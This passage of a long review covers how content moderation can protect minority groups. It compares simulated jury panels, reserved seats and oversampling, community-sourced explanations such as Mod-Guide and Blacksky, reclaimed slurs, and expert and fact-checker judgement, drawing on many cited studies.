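Suppose $a$ is 30% and $b$ is 10% for everybody. A group with 12% of the pool gets 12.4%, and the other 88% get 27.6%. The two are equal only if each side has half the pool. That break-even point depends on how far the two sides' standards differ, not on the group's share of the population. A proportional pool is fair by headcount, but it protects everyone equally only if their standards are similar.

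With majority voting, LGB users had to make up roughly 70% of the pool to break even, and Black users roughly 60%. Part of that rise comes from a change in the data. Chen and Lee had to estimate most of the votes for panels of several people, and with estimated votes the LGB break-even point is about 54% even for a single reviewer, based on a straight line between their published endpoints.

Being outnumbered cannot fully explain the gap, since a group with 60% of the pool forms the majority on about two-thirds of five-person panels. Another cause may be that, in Chen and Lee's regressions, Black and LGB respondents' willingness to remove a comment rose less steeply with the toxicity they perceived than other people's did. Their votes therefore removed less of what they found toxic, and giving them more seats cannot close that part of the gap. These respondents may tolerate some speech they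 dislike. But careless answers would produce the same pattern, because people who click at random make up a larger share of a small category than of a large one.

### How far to trust the simulation

The most serious problem is that one person often supplies both the vote and the rating. About three-quarters of the comments that Black respondents rated have a rating from only one of them. When that respondent also moderates the comment, the simulation compares that person's vote with their own rating, and the two tend to match. Adding Black moderators produces more of these matches, so Black users' measured protection would rise even if Black and White respondents had identical standards. Arbitrary groups, such as people born on a Tuesday, would also show some in-group protection, so rerunning the simulation with them would reveal how much of the effect is real.

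The results for Hispanic users suggest that the distortion is large for the smallest groups. Hispanic respondents rated only 12% of the comments, and 93% of those have a single Hispanic rating. Switching from the general-population pool to the Reddit pool or the pool with moderation experience cut Hispanic users' protection from 26.6% to about 15%. When Chen and Lee repeated the comparison with estimated votes on all the comments, the same switch lowered their protection by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

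The estimated votes are also imperfect. The model that produced them, which is similar to jury learning's, at first reproduced only about half of the real gaps between groups on the most toxic comments. Chen and Lee corrected this by tying each group's predicted votes to that group's toxicity ratings. Since a single person often supplied the rating, the correction probably brings back some of the original problem. The direction of the results is more believable than any particular percentage, because it held under every voting rule they tried.

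Three features of the design limit what the numbers say about a real platform:

- The respondents were paid American volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Only 462 were Hispanic and 922 Asian, so a simulated pool that is 90% Hispanic reuses the same few people.
- Nobody gave them a platform's rules to apply. Clear rules might bring reviewers' decisions closer together.
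- The outcome is perceived toxicity, which gives no credit for leaving a good comment up. A team could score well by deleting everything that a group finds even mildly unpleasant.

### Other evidence on who notices what

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, avoided the overlap between votes and ratings by having 20 to 30 people rate every item. Their 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, judged 1,000 AI-generated images along with their prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and looked for images that the first panel would usually call unsafe and the second safe. For South Asian, Latino and Black raters, they found 24 to 28 such images each among the 450 that concerned bias, or about 6%, in a set chosen to be contentious. The differences were generally smaller for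 violent and sexually explicit images.

Raters trained in safety policy had already rated the same images and missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters found harmful. The choice of raters evidently still matters even when they have written rules and training. However, Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether training or background caused the misses.

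Ratings of chatbot conversations also differ widely between groups. Davani and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Building AI for the pluralistic society*, report that South Asian women were 53% less likely than White men to rate a conversation safe. But some disagreement in such data comes from misunderstanding the task rather than from different values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted simple rules to each annotator's labels and found that some people had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, when the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. The remedy is clearer instructions, since giving those labels more weight would amplify the misunderstanding.

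Other researchers, like Brown and colleagues, find that demographics explain very little. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters' traits accounted for about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about an item, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

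Both sets of findings can be true. Individual quirks outweigh group differences when one person is compared with another, but averaging over many people cancels out the quirks and leaves any shared tendency. Wang and colleagues show that the variance due to quirks is divided by the number of people averaged, so a panel with one reserved seat gets mostly one person's quirks. In the image data, a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater with a probability of only 0.57, the largest difference between any two ethnic groups. One Black reviewer would often be more lenient than a White reviewer on the same panel. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs that communities have reclaimed, adds that sorting people into insiders and outsiders misses real disagreement among the insiders.

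### What it costs to give a group more weight

A platform has several options if it wants to protect a small group better than a proportional pool does. It can *oversample* the group, making its share of the judging pool larger than its share of the population. It can reserve seats for the group's members on every panel, or only on panels that judge posts about the group. Or it can lower the number of votes needed to remove a post.

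We can compare them using two posts and the group that makes up 12% of the pool. The first post is the coded insult, which every member of the group and no one outside it would vote to remove. The second is harmless, but each reviewer has a 10% chance of voting to remove it by mistake.

| Rule for a panel of five | Insult removed | Harmless post removed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, proportional pool | 1.4% | 0.9% |
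| Majority, group oversampled to 40% | 32% | 0.9% |
| Majority, two seats reserved | 32% | 0.9% |
| Majority, three seats reserved | 100% | 0.9% |
| Any two votes, proportional pool | 11% | 8% |
| Any one vote, proportional pool | 47% | 41% |

Lowering the threshold to a single vote removes too much speech and widens the gaps between groups. In Chen and Lee's data, 46% of comments had at least one respondent who wanted removal and at least one who didn't. With about five ratings per comment, a one-vote rule would therefore delete close to half of a collection in which only 15% of judgements favoured removal. In the four benchmark pools, LGB users trailed others by 4 to 6 points under majority-of-five and by 8 to 16 under the one-vote rule. The gaps widen because any one reviewer can have a comment removed, and most reviewers are outsiders. A panel of five almost always includes someone who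 objects to what outsiders dislike, but it includes a member of the 12% group less than half the time. The rule can also delete anyone's speech, including posts by members of the group that someone else finds distasteful.

Reserved seats look much better in the table, partly because judges make only random mistakes about the harmless post. If the insult were replaced with fair criticism of the group's leaders that every member would remove and no outsider would, the percentages in the first column would stay the same. No voting rule can distinguish a harm that outsiders fail to see from an opinion that they are right to tolerate, so reserved seats harm the group's critics. They also harm dissenters within the group when most members object to a post and a few don't. Reserving seats on every panel extends the group's added power to remove posts to those in which it has no special stake.

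Assigning seats by topic, as Gordon and colleagues do with hashtags, limits a group's say to posts about that group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, defend giving the targeted group this say because its members have a stake in the decision and relevant knowledge. Their model predicts which group a statement is about, then how members of that group would rate it. Davani and Prabhakaran describe a related approach that identifies the groups with distinctive views on a task and recruits raters from them. In simulations, it caught more of the problems that minority raters flag, without lowering overall precision.

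Topic-dependent seats, which give a group more say over posts about itself, can also keep posts up. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, three from members of the group discussed and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders generally saw more toxicity. They flagged posts about women, Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people that members considered harmless, but more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. More seats for members would therefore restore some posts about the first four groups and remove more posts about Asian people. The posts were machine-generated, so the rates may differ on a real platform. The pattern still qualifies the simulation's results, because Black and LGB respondents, who wanted more removal across comments of every kind, may want less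 on posts about their own group.

Whether extra seats can restore speech also depends on how the system uses them. Oesterling and colleagues suggest supplementing the rules learned from majority votes with rules that underrepresented groups apply. Adding a rule requires a pattern in a whole group's labels, so one oversensitive reviewer cannot trigger it. However, the added rules can only make content count as more unsafe, so the method would catch harm that the majority misses but would not correct cases where people outside the group wrongly flag content as harmful.

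A mixed panel does not protect minority views if a later step averages them away. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained one classifier on majority labels and a second to predict how each of 106 annotators would label a post, then averaged the second classifier's predictions across all the annotators. On posts that had divided the annotators, the first classifier matched an outvoted annotator's label 29% of the time and the second 31%. The data do not record who the outvoted annotators were, so the result shows a loss of dissent in general, not of any particular group's views.

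### Who reports, and who does the work

Reviewers can vote only on posts that reach them, and many posts do so because users report them. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) showed Americans made-up comments that differed only in which side they attacked, and asked them to flag any they would normally report. Across five experiments on party politics, vaccination, climate change and abortion, people were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse aimed at their own side.

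When both sides are equally biased towards their own, abuse of the smaller side still gets fewer reports. Suppose 1,000 people see each abusive comment, 120 of them from a minority, and everyone flags 50% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 35% of the abuse aimed at the other. Abuse of the minority gets 368 reports and abuse of the majority gets 482. A platform that reviews the most-reported comments first would deal with abuse of the majority sooner, even with a perfectly balanced panel of reviewers. The experiments did not cover race or sexuality, and people surely flag more comments when they have just been asked to, so the size of this effect on a real platform is unknown.

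Oversampling also burdens the people it recruits. If a group with 12% of the pool fills three of every five seats, each member reviews eleven times as many posts as each outsider. With topic-dependent seats, many of those posts will be abuse aimed at the reviewer's own group. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that such work should be voluntary and properly paid, with warnings about the content and mental-health support. Assigning raters at random would not solve the problem, because even fifteen random raters would include nobody from the group on 15% of posts. *NUTMEG* (2025), which tested a method for recovering a subgroup's opinion from noisy labels, similarly found in simulated data that each item needed more ratings when the group was smaller. A platform could save effort by calling on members only for posts that seem to target them, but those posts are the hardest for them to read.

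## Building moderation on a community's own knowledge

A group member's vote on a post doesn't record the reason for it. If a Hindu reviewer in Bangladesh votes to remove a post about temple idols, neither the post's writer nor the next reviewer learns why it was hurtful. Some projects therefore collect people's reasons, as explanations, written rules or examples, and have a model or a team of moderators apply them.

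### What outsiders and general models miss

Moderation tools miss coded hate and flag harmless posts by and about minorities. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services during 2024, including Jigsaw's Perspective. Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in a collection of long comments with explicit abuse, and 75.4% in a partly machine-generated collection of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and hints instead of slurs. Some of these misses are due to the cut-off score for flagging a text, since Perspective still scored a hateful text from the implicit collection above a harmless one 83% of the time. A site could catch more hate by lowering the cut-off, but it would also flag more than the 1.2% of harmless texts that Perspective flagged in the test.

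The services also rely on identity words such as "black". Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Dialect causes similar errors. The University of Washington's Allen School (2019) reported that in one dataset a tool marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% in general American English. White supremacists often avoid swearing, so ADL's *Language of White Supremacy* recommends giving profanity less weight. How well a group fares also depends on which service a platform uses. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that seven systems classified identical hate speech inconsistently, especially for some groups.

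People who describe racism they have suffered run into a related problem, because their accounts often repeat the insults. *Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023) compared such accounts on neighbourhood social networks with posts about bad experiences that had nothing to do with race. Algorithms and human users both suppressed the accounts of discrimination more, so they were probably not just reacting to unpleasant posts. People who saw the suppression felt more alienated from the community and the platform, and Black Americans who saw it thought worse of the community and their own place in it. Reframing the platform's guidelines made users less inclined to suppress these posts, whatever the users' politics, so part of the problem seems to be how people understand the rules.

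*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites a survey in which Black users, trans users and conservatives all reported frequent removals. Black and trans users described losing posts that followed the rules and were about their own experiences, while conservatives had typically lost posts under rules on hate speech or misinformation. The survey relied on users' own reports, so it can't show how often the platforms were wrong.

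### Reclaimed slurs, and why insiders disagree about them

A reclaimed slur is an insult that some of its targets now use among themselves, out of pride or friendship. Whether a post containing one is hateful depends on who wrote it and to whom, and a classifier usually doesn't have that information.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April 2026, examined whether members of the targeted communities could supply the answer. The researchers chose 100 posts for each of three slurs: the f-word aimed at gay men, the n-word and the b-word. They recruited 21 LGBTQIA+ people, Black people and women through networks for AI researchers, such as Queer in AI and Black in AI. Six to nine people judged each slur. They said whether it was derogatory in the post, whether it was reclaimed, and whether a moderation model should report the post as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, once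 assuming the post's author belonged to the targeted group and once assuming the author did not.

Agreement was low on everything, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance):

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory here? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Is it reclaimed? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
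| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One annotator took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" to be about Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. But telling annotators which group the author belonged to did not make them agree more. Interviews with seven of them suggested that differences in upbringing and identity played a part. One trans interviewee did not use the f-slur, regarding it as a word that gay men who are not trans had reclaimed.

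The individual figures are shaky because there were so few annotators and a classifier had picked the posts for being very toxic or not toxic at all. Alpha also falls sharply when nearly everyone gives the same answer, which may explain the −0.06 for outsiders using the n-word. Even so, a platform that reserved seats for Black reviewers would still have to decide which Black reviewers to appoint.

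Perspective's errors were more one-sided than the annotators' disagreements. The researchers compared its score for each post with the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed an outsider had written the post, and 0.42 when they assumed a Black author. Perspective never scored a post containing the word below 0.40, so in effect it scored every such post as if an outsider had written it. For the b-word, which has become common in mainstream culture, its scores were slightly closer to what annotators wanted for posts by group members than for posts by outsiders.

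Perspective is being phased out, and platforms are replacing it with language models that take a written moderation policy as input. This should help in principle, since the policy can make an exception for reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems on the same 300 posts. None agreed reliably with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general ones.

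The written policy did not cause every error. Meta's LlamaGuard 3, for example, has a rule against content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't do. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the systems that could take such instructions changed their justifications more than their decisions. The models included GPT-4o and several small open models, so stronger recent models may do better, though disagreement among the annotators limits how much better.

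### Mod-Guide: putting a community's explanations before the model

A two-sentence definition leaves out most of what members know. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave a model longer explanations from two minorities in Bangladesh, where most people are Bengali Muslims. The two groups were Hindus, the largest religious minority, and the Chakma, the largest Indigenous ethnic minority.

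In October and November 2024, eleven Hindus joined a secret Facebook group and eleven Chakma people joined a secret WhatsApp group. Each week the researchers asked them for posts that they found insensitive but that acquaintances from the majority or platform moderators had dismissed. Members also explained what was wrong with each post, drawing on scripture, human rights documents and their own lives. In one post, the writer mocked people guarding temple idols, said that Islamic faith did not call for guarding them, and offered to come if the idols needed breaking. In response, a member explained why many worshippers need a physical image, quoting the Hindu teacher Swami Vivekananda. The groups produced 132 examples with explanations, 53 from the Hindu group and 79 from the Chakma group.

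Mod-Guide uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model before it answers:

1. The system cuts the examples and explanations into short pieces and computes an embedding for each, so that pieces with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. A writer submits a text and picks a role for the model: teacher, mediator, judge, representative of Bangladeshi society, or protector of minorities.
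3. The system turns the request into a search and finds the two pieces closest to it in meaning.
4. GPT-4 reads the text, the instructions for its role and the retrieved pieces, and answers briefly in Bengali.

Demographic prompting has a model simulate a Hindu's view, whereas retrieval gives it text that particular Hindus wrote. Das and colleagues also preferred retrieval to further training because people can trace the feedback to an explanation, and the community can add or revise explanations at any time.

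The mediator told the writer of the post about idols that it might offend people who value idol worship, and suggested rewording it to promote mutual respect. The feedback did not mention the offer to break the idols. Attacks on Hindus in Bangladesh have increased in recent decades, so the offer is arguably a threat, and advice on tone is a poor response to a threat. The role of judge suits such a post better, because the judge is instructed to decide whether to keep or remove it.

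Das and colleagues showed statistically that retrieval changed the model's answers, but adding almost any text to a prompt would do that. They also asked one expert from each community to check answers about ten posts. One post said that people who wanted the army out of the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where most of the Chakma participants lived, did not know much. Without retrieval, GPT-4 found nothing insensitive in it. With retrieval, it called the post dismissive and suggested a version that invited discussion, which the Chakma expert found more accurate. On the statement that Hindus should not worship idols, the Hindu expert found GPT-4's answer shallow without retrieval and more nuanced with it. Another post called Indigenous people "upojati" (literally "sub-nation"), a term they find offensive, and aimed a sexual obscenity at Indigenous women. The feedback addressed only the first insult,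 with or without retrieval.

15 people chose which of the five roles gave the most useful feedback. Bengali and Indigenous participants differed in their choices (p = 0.01), while Hindu and Muslim participants did not clearly differ (p = 0.60). This test compared roles, so it does not show that users prefer answers with retrieval.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the test posts came from the collection itself, so the system could look up the post it was judging, along with its explanation. The test therefore didn't measure how well the system handles new insults. It also didn't measure how often the system flags harmless posts, because members had found all 132 examples insensitive. Holding back a third of the examples from the collection and mixing them with ordinary posts about temples and the hills would test both.

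### Recognising what a community likes

Communities also have their own ideas of what deserves a prominent place. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise it, using 75,000 comments posted in 2016 and 2017 in 15 subreddits (Reddit's topic communities). A comment counted as valued if its score, upvotes minus downvotes, was in the top 5% for its subreddit. The researchers compared these comments with an equal number from the bottom 70%.

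| Method | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Ranking by low toxicity | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, shown only the comment | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, also shown the community's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Small language model trained on the votes, with the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT (a text classifier) trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

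Ranking by low toxicity did worse than guessing, so a feed that rewarded politeness alone would rank some of what these communities enjoy too low. Language models with a plain prompt rejected over 80% of the valued comments. When the researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes, they found that it often rejected short, funny or profane comments as low effort and failed to recognise in-jokes in gaming communities. It also accepted comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of the standards of expert communities such as r/AskHistorians.

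The 80% figure probably overstates the gaps in the models' knowledge. The plain prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half of the test comments were. A model that applied the 5% cutoff literally would answer "no" nearly every time. The prompted models also gave yes-or-no answers, a disadvantage on a measure that rewards finely graded scores. And GPT-4o is now an old model.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that platforms should move towards separate models for each community. Their results support training on votes much more strongly than using separate models, which improved ModernBERT's average by only 0.01. Votes also mostly reflect the majority's views, so a model trained on votes from a mostly male subreddit will give little weight to the views of the women in it.

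### Blacksky: a community that runs its own service

On Bluesky, a community can apply its own rules without waiting for the company to adopt them. Services called labelers attach labels to posts and accounts, and users choose which labelers to subscribe to. According to Bluesky, each app decides which labelers it supports and whether a label hides a post, blurs it or does nothing.

Blacksky runs feeds, a labeler and a web app for Black users. Its founder, Rudy Fraser, argues in *The Moderation article* that the internet has been anti-Black from the beginning. Blacksky's labels cover anti-Black harassment, violence, white supremacist rhetoric, misleading synthetic media, the exposure of private information and intimate images shared without consent. Another label covers *misogynoir*, which general moderation rules seldom name. Misogynoir is abuse that combines racism and sexism against Black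 women, such as the stereotype of the "angry Black woman".

The rules on slurs make the distinctions that Perspective missed. A slur directed at a Black person breaks the rules even if the writer masks some of its letters. Black users may reclaim a slur among friends, and people may quote one to condemn it. Moderators also generally allow slurs in song lyrics.

Users report posts privately, and Blacksky warns them against denouncing posts in public because harassers may target them in return. A team of moderators reviews the reports and usually passes threats straight to an administrator. Blacksky's moderation guide doesn't specify the team's size or whether its members are paid. Moderators can label a post or account, remove a post from Blacksky's feeds, or stop an account from seeing the feeds, a measure called "Banned from TV". They cannot delete anything from Bluesky. The labels reach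 only people who subscribe to the labeler or use Blacksky's app, where it is built in. Subscribers can set each label to hide posts, show a warning or do nothing.

Blacksky also depends on the platform's automation. Its feeds automatically drop anything that Bluesky's AI-based labeler labels, usually as soon as someone posts it. If that labeler mistakes a reclaimed slur for abuse, the post disappears from the feed before Blacksky's more careful rule can apply. The Bluesky app also has the company's own moderation built in, so a community service there can more easily add protection than restore speech.

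### What this approach asks of a community

In all these systems, someone has to decide which members' knowledge counts. Das and colleagues made the defensible choice to recruit most of their Hindu participants from underprivileged castes, partly to keep upper-caste interpretations from dominating. Blacksky's label for anti-Black rhetoric also covers "internalized anti-blackness", including some views about how Black people ought to behave. Blacksky's moderators may therefore label a Black user's opinion about other Black people.

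Competition between labelers is a partial answer. A user who dislikes Blacksky's judgement can turn a label off or subscribe to a different labeler without leaving Bluesky. A collection of explanations can also hold several views at once, as Mod-Guide's does on idols. But the model gets only the explanations that the search retrieves. If two of ten explanations of a post dissented and the search picked two of the ten at random, it would miss both dissenting ones 62% of the time. Retrieving explanations that disagree with each other would be an easy improvement.

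The work is also hard, and either unpaid or badly paid. In the study of reclaimed slurs, 54 people signed up, and the 21 who finished each received a $45 gift card for reading 100 posts containing slurs, or 45 cents a post. One written explanation can inform feedback on many similar posts, while a vote applies to only one. But explanations go out of date as insults change, and a service like Blacksky needs people every day. Keller, Husovec and Knodel (2025) reminded the company in *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input* that distributed moderation involves costly work. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* (2024) offered small grants to labelers, but these are unlikely to cover moderators' wages year after year.

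Writing down a community's norms can also expose them. People alter the spelling of words to get past filters, and a public list of those spellings would help platforms block them and help harassers imitate them. Mod-Guide's feedback repeats some of the wording of members' explanations, so something written in a secret group can reach the person who caused the offence. An exception for reclaimed slurs requires someone to judge whether the author belongs to the group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* opposes having software predict this, because it would support surveillance. Bluesky doesn't show publicly who subscribes to a labeler, but the servers that handle subscriptions can work it out. A community could limit these risks by keeping its explanations on its own computers and running a small model there, and the results from Reddit suggest that a small model can be good enough for some tasks.

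None of this protects members outside the community's own space. A post that Blacksky labels as harassment stays visible to everyone who doesn't use its labels, including people who might join in. One person interviewed about reclaimed slurs described how some communities respond by organising members to report an abusive account all at once. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* reports that harassers use the same tactic against sex workers and LGBTQ+ people, and a platform that only counts reports cannot distinguish the two kinds of campaign. Mod-Guide could reach further, because it advises writers from the majority before they post. But they have to want the advice, and someone who offers to break idols is unlikely to want advice on how Hindus will take the offer.

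## How expert judgement enters ranking and moderation

Experts can know things about a post that most readers don't. A clinician may recognise a diet tip as a symptom of illness, and a fact-checker may have phoned the hospital named in a rumour. Ranking and moderation systems can use this knowledge at five points, each with its own weaknesses.

| What the experts do | What the system does with it | Example |
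|---|---|---|
| Define a harm | Scores posts against the definition | Clinicians' list of eating-disorder harms |
| Label examples | Learns to label or rank other posts | YouTube videos labelled by trained students |
| Rate news outlets | Gives every article its outlet's score | NewsGuard |
| Write or review rules | Applies the rules to all users | Instagram's policy on self-harm |
| Flag or check single posts | Reviews the posts sooner, or shows them to fewer people | EU trusted flaggers, Meta's fact-checkers |

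### Defining and labelling harm

An expert definition of a harm works much like a social scientist's scale for scoring values. Winecoff and Klyman worked with clinicians to define seven ways in which AI systems can worsen eating disorders. The list includes encouraging disordered behaviour, helping people hide symptoms, producing "thinspiration" (material that glorifies thinness) and spreading narrow ideas about who gets ill. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, turned the list into a scoring guide for chatbot answers, which a platform could adapt for posts. A language model gives an answer 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high on each of the seven harms, and the total becomes a percentage:

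$$\text{safety}=\frac{1}{14}\sum_{k=1}^{7}s_k$$

Good scores can make up for a bad one, as with weighted values in a feed. An answer that explains how to hide symptoms from a parent but is otherwise faultless gets 12 of 14 points, or 86%. The clinicians' knowledge went into the seven definitions, and weighting them equally was a separate decision.

The same advice can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. The researchers gave three models 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum, both alone and with short invented biographies of the person asking. High-risk answers were about twice as common without a biography, although the questions often contained hints such as pro-anorexia jargon. Safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points when the biography included explicit signs of an eating disorder. A definition applied only to a post therefore misses part of what a clinician would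 consider. A feed could take the user into account, but it would have to infer illness from what people watch, which many would find intrusive.

Experts can label examples instead of writing a definition. Jo and Wojcieszak (2025), in *MetaHarm*, compared three sets of labels for the same 19,422 YouTube videos, drawn from searches and channels likely to turn up harmful material. The "domain experts" were ten communication and digital media students, trained on a list of six kinds of harm. They labelled 78% of the videos harmful, compared with 65% for crowdworkers and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. All three gave the same label to 29% of the videos, about the share expected if each had labelled at random at those rates.

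GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.70 against the students' labels and the crowd scored 0.52, where guessing gets 0.5. Haste may explain some of the crowd's result, since workers typically spent about 44 seconds on each video and agreed little with one another. But some workers may have known as much as the students and rejected their definition of harm, which includes gameplay videos as "addictive" and celebrity gossip as "clickbait". The students agreed with each other on 87% of labels for addictive content but only 59% for hate and harassment, where members of the targeted groups would probably have had more to contribute.

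A ranking system can use labelled videos as examples in a prompt. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) had a model compare every pair of videos in a list of 20 and name the more harmful one, then moved the most frequently named videos to the bottom. When half the videos were harmful, 86% of the first five were harmless after re-ranking, compared with 79% when OpenAI's moderation tool did the ranking. When only a tenth were harmful, 90.5% of the first five were harmless, barely above the 90% expected from a random order. The researchers chose the most typical example from each cluster of harmful videos, so labels on unusual videos, where expertise should matter most, were left out of the prompt.

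Experts are also in short supply. *MMMMM* (2026), a study of misinformation that combines text and images, used a language model for labelling partly because experts are slow, expensive and hard to find for underrepresented languages and regions. Crowdworkers are hard to substitute for them because they also need to know the language and its politics. But checking the model still requires labels from these hard-to-find people, as it does with demographic prompting.

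### Rating outlets, writing rules and flagging posts

Experts can cover more content by rating whole news outlets instead of individual articles. NewsGuard, for example, employs journalists who score outlets from 0 to 100 on standards such as correcting errors. A ranking system can apply an outlet's score to everything it publishes, including stories it has just published. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, object that quality varies too much within an outlet for this to identify false articles reliably. If ordinary people do the rating, new and specialised outlets suffer even when they are accurate, because people overwhelmingly distrust outlets they haven't heard of. A small newspaper serving a minority could lose readers this way. It could also lose them if no expert has rated it and the platform treats a missing score as a bad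 one.

Experts influence the most content when they help write a platform's rules, but they also have the least control over how their advice is used. In 2019, after consulting mental-health experts, Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm. It still allowed non-graphic images, such as healed scars, but stopped showing them in search and recommendations. The company decided how to turn the advice into rules and how much to spend on enforcing them. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on workshops with 33 moderation professionals from industry and civil society, who agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable. But companies evidently do not always follow the judgement of the experts they employ. The participants described companies that underinvest in safety and write vague, Western-centred rules because a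 single policy has to serve the whole world.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from expert organisations called *trusted flaggers*. A national regulator can grant this status to an organisation that is skilled at detecting illegal content, independent of the platforms, and careful and accurate in its reports. Platforms still decide what to do about each reported post, and the regulator can withdraw the status if too many reports are inaccurate. Germany's regulator first granted it in October 2024, to REspect!, a reporting centre for online hate, and critics objected that the state was choosing who could get speech removed.

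This priority covers only illegal content. Most posts that encourage extreme dieting are lawful, so an organisation of clinicians could not use the status against them. Unless the platform hires more reviewers, handling some reports faster means handling others more slowly, so a community without an accredited organisation could wait longer than before.

### How far experts agree

Allen and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers research 207 articles that Facebook's systems had picked out, many because they seemed likely to be false. The fact-checkers could call an article true, misleading or false, or say they couldn't tell. All three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 (0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest). These articles were hard to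 judge, so the rate of disagreement may not apply to articles in general. Even so, the fact-checkers disagreed often enough that a platform should not demote an article on the verdict of only one.

The same articles went to 1,128 Americans, who read only the headline and opening. With 22 ratings per article, balanced between the parties and given with the publisher's name visible, the crowd's average had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. That looks better than the fact-checkers' own 0.62, but the comparison favours the crowd. The 0.62 is the correlation between two individual fact-checkers, whereas the crowd was compared with an average of three, which contains less noise and is easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker had a correlation of 0.62 with each of the others, the correlation with their average would be about

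$$0.62\times\sqrt{\frac{3}{1+2\times 0.62}}\approx 0.72$$

By this standard, the crowd comes close to matching one professional but falls short. This narrows the apparent conflict with a rival study, whose researchers wrote in Tech Policy Press that none of their ways of combining ordinary people's ratings matched a single fact-checker, even though their fact-checkers did only internet research. A crowd that nearly matches a professional is still very useful because it can cover far more articles.

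Moderators are experts in their community's rules, and they disagree too. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits over five years, ending in November 2022. About one in seven entries belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators took opposing actions on the same comment. Bots counted as moderators and were involved in nearly half of these entries. Often a bot removed a comment because of a keyword and a person restored it. For example, one filter meant to catch discussion of transgender topics matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched". Disputes among humans alone made up about 7% of the log.

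Even that 7% is only a rough measure of how often moderators disagree. A dispute appears in the log only if a second moderator looks at the comment and reverses the first, so many undisputed comments may never have had a second check. Bulk actions, such as removing a whole discussion and later restoring it, add disputes that have little to do with judgement. The study could also use only subreddits that publish their logs, so most of those it covered were political or controversial.

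Cases that human moderators disagreed about were more likely to involve trolling, harassment and organised raids from other subreddits, while undisputed cases were more likely to involve formatting and spam. Suicide accounted for 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones. Language models were little help with disputed cases. The best of six, Meta's Llama 70B, scored 0.61 out of 1 on undisputed cases but 0.51 on disputed ones, which is about what guessing would score.

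### Meta's move from fact-checkers to community notes

Until April 2025, fact-checkers directly affected what Americans saw on Facebook and Instagram. PolitiFact, one of Meta's partners, described how the process worked. Meta picked out posts that might be false, and the fact-checkers chose which claims to investigate, did original reporting and rated the claims. Meta then showed posts rated false or misleading to fewer people and notified those who had shared them.

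Meta had announced in January that it would end the US programme and introduce *community notes*, short pieces of context that users write and rate. A note appears only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Unlike a fact-check, a note doesn't lower a post's rank, so the change removed expert judgement from both ranking and labelling.

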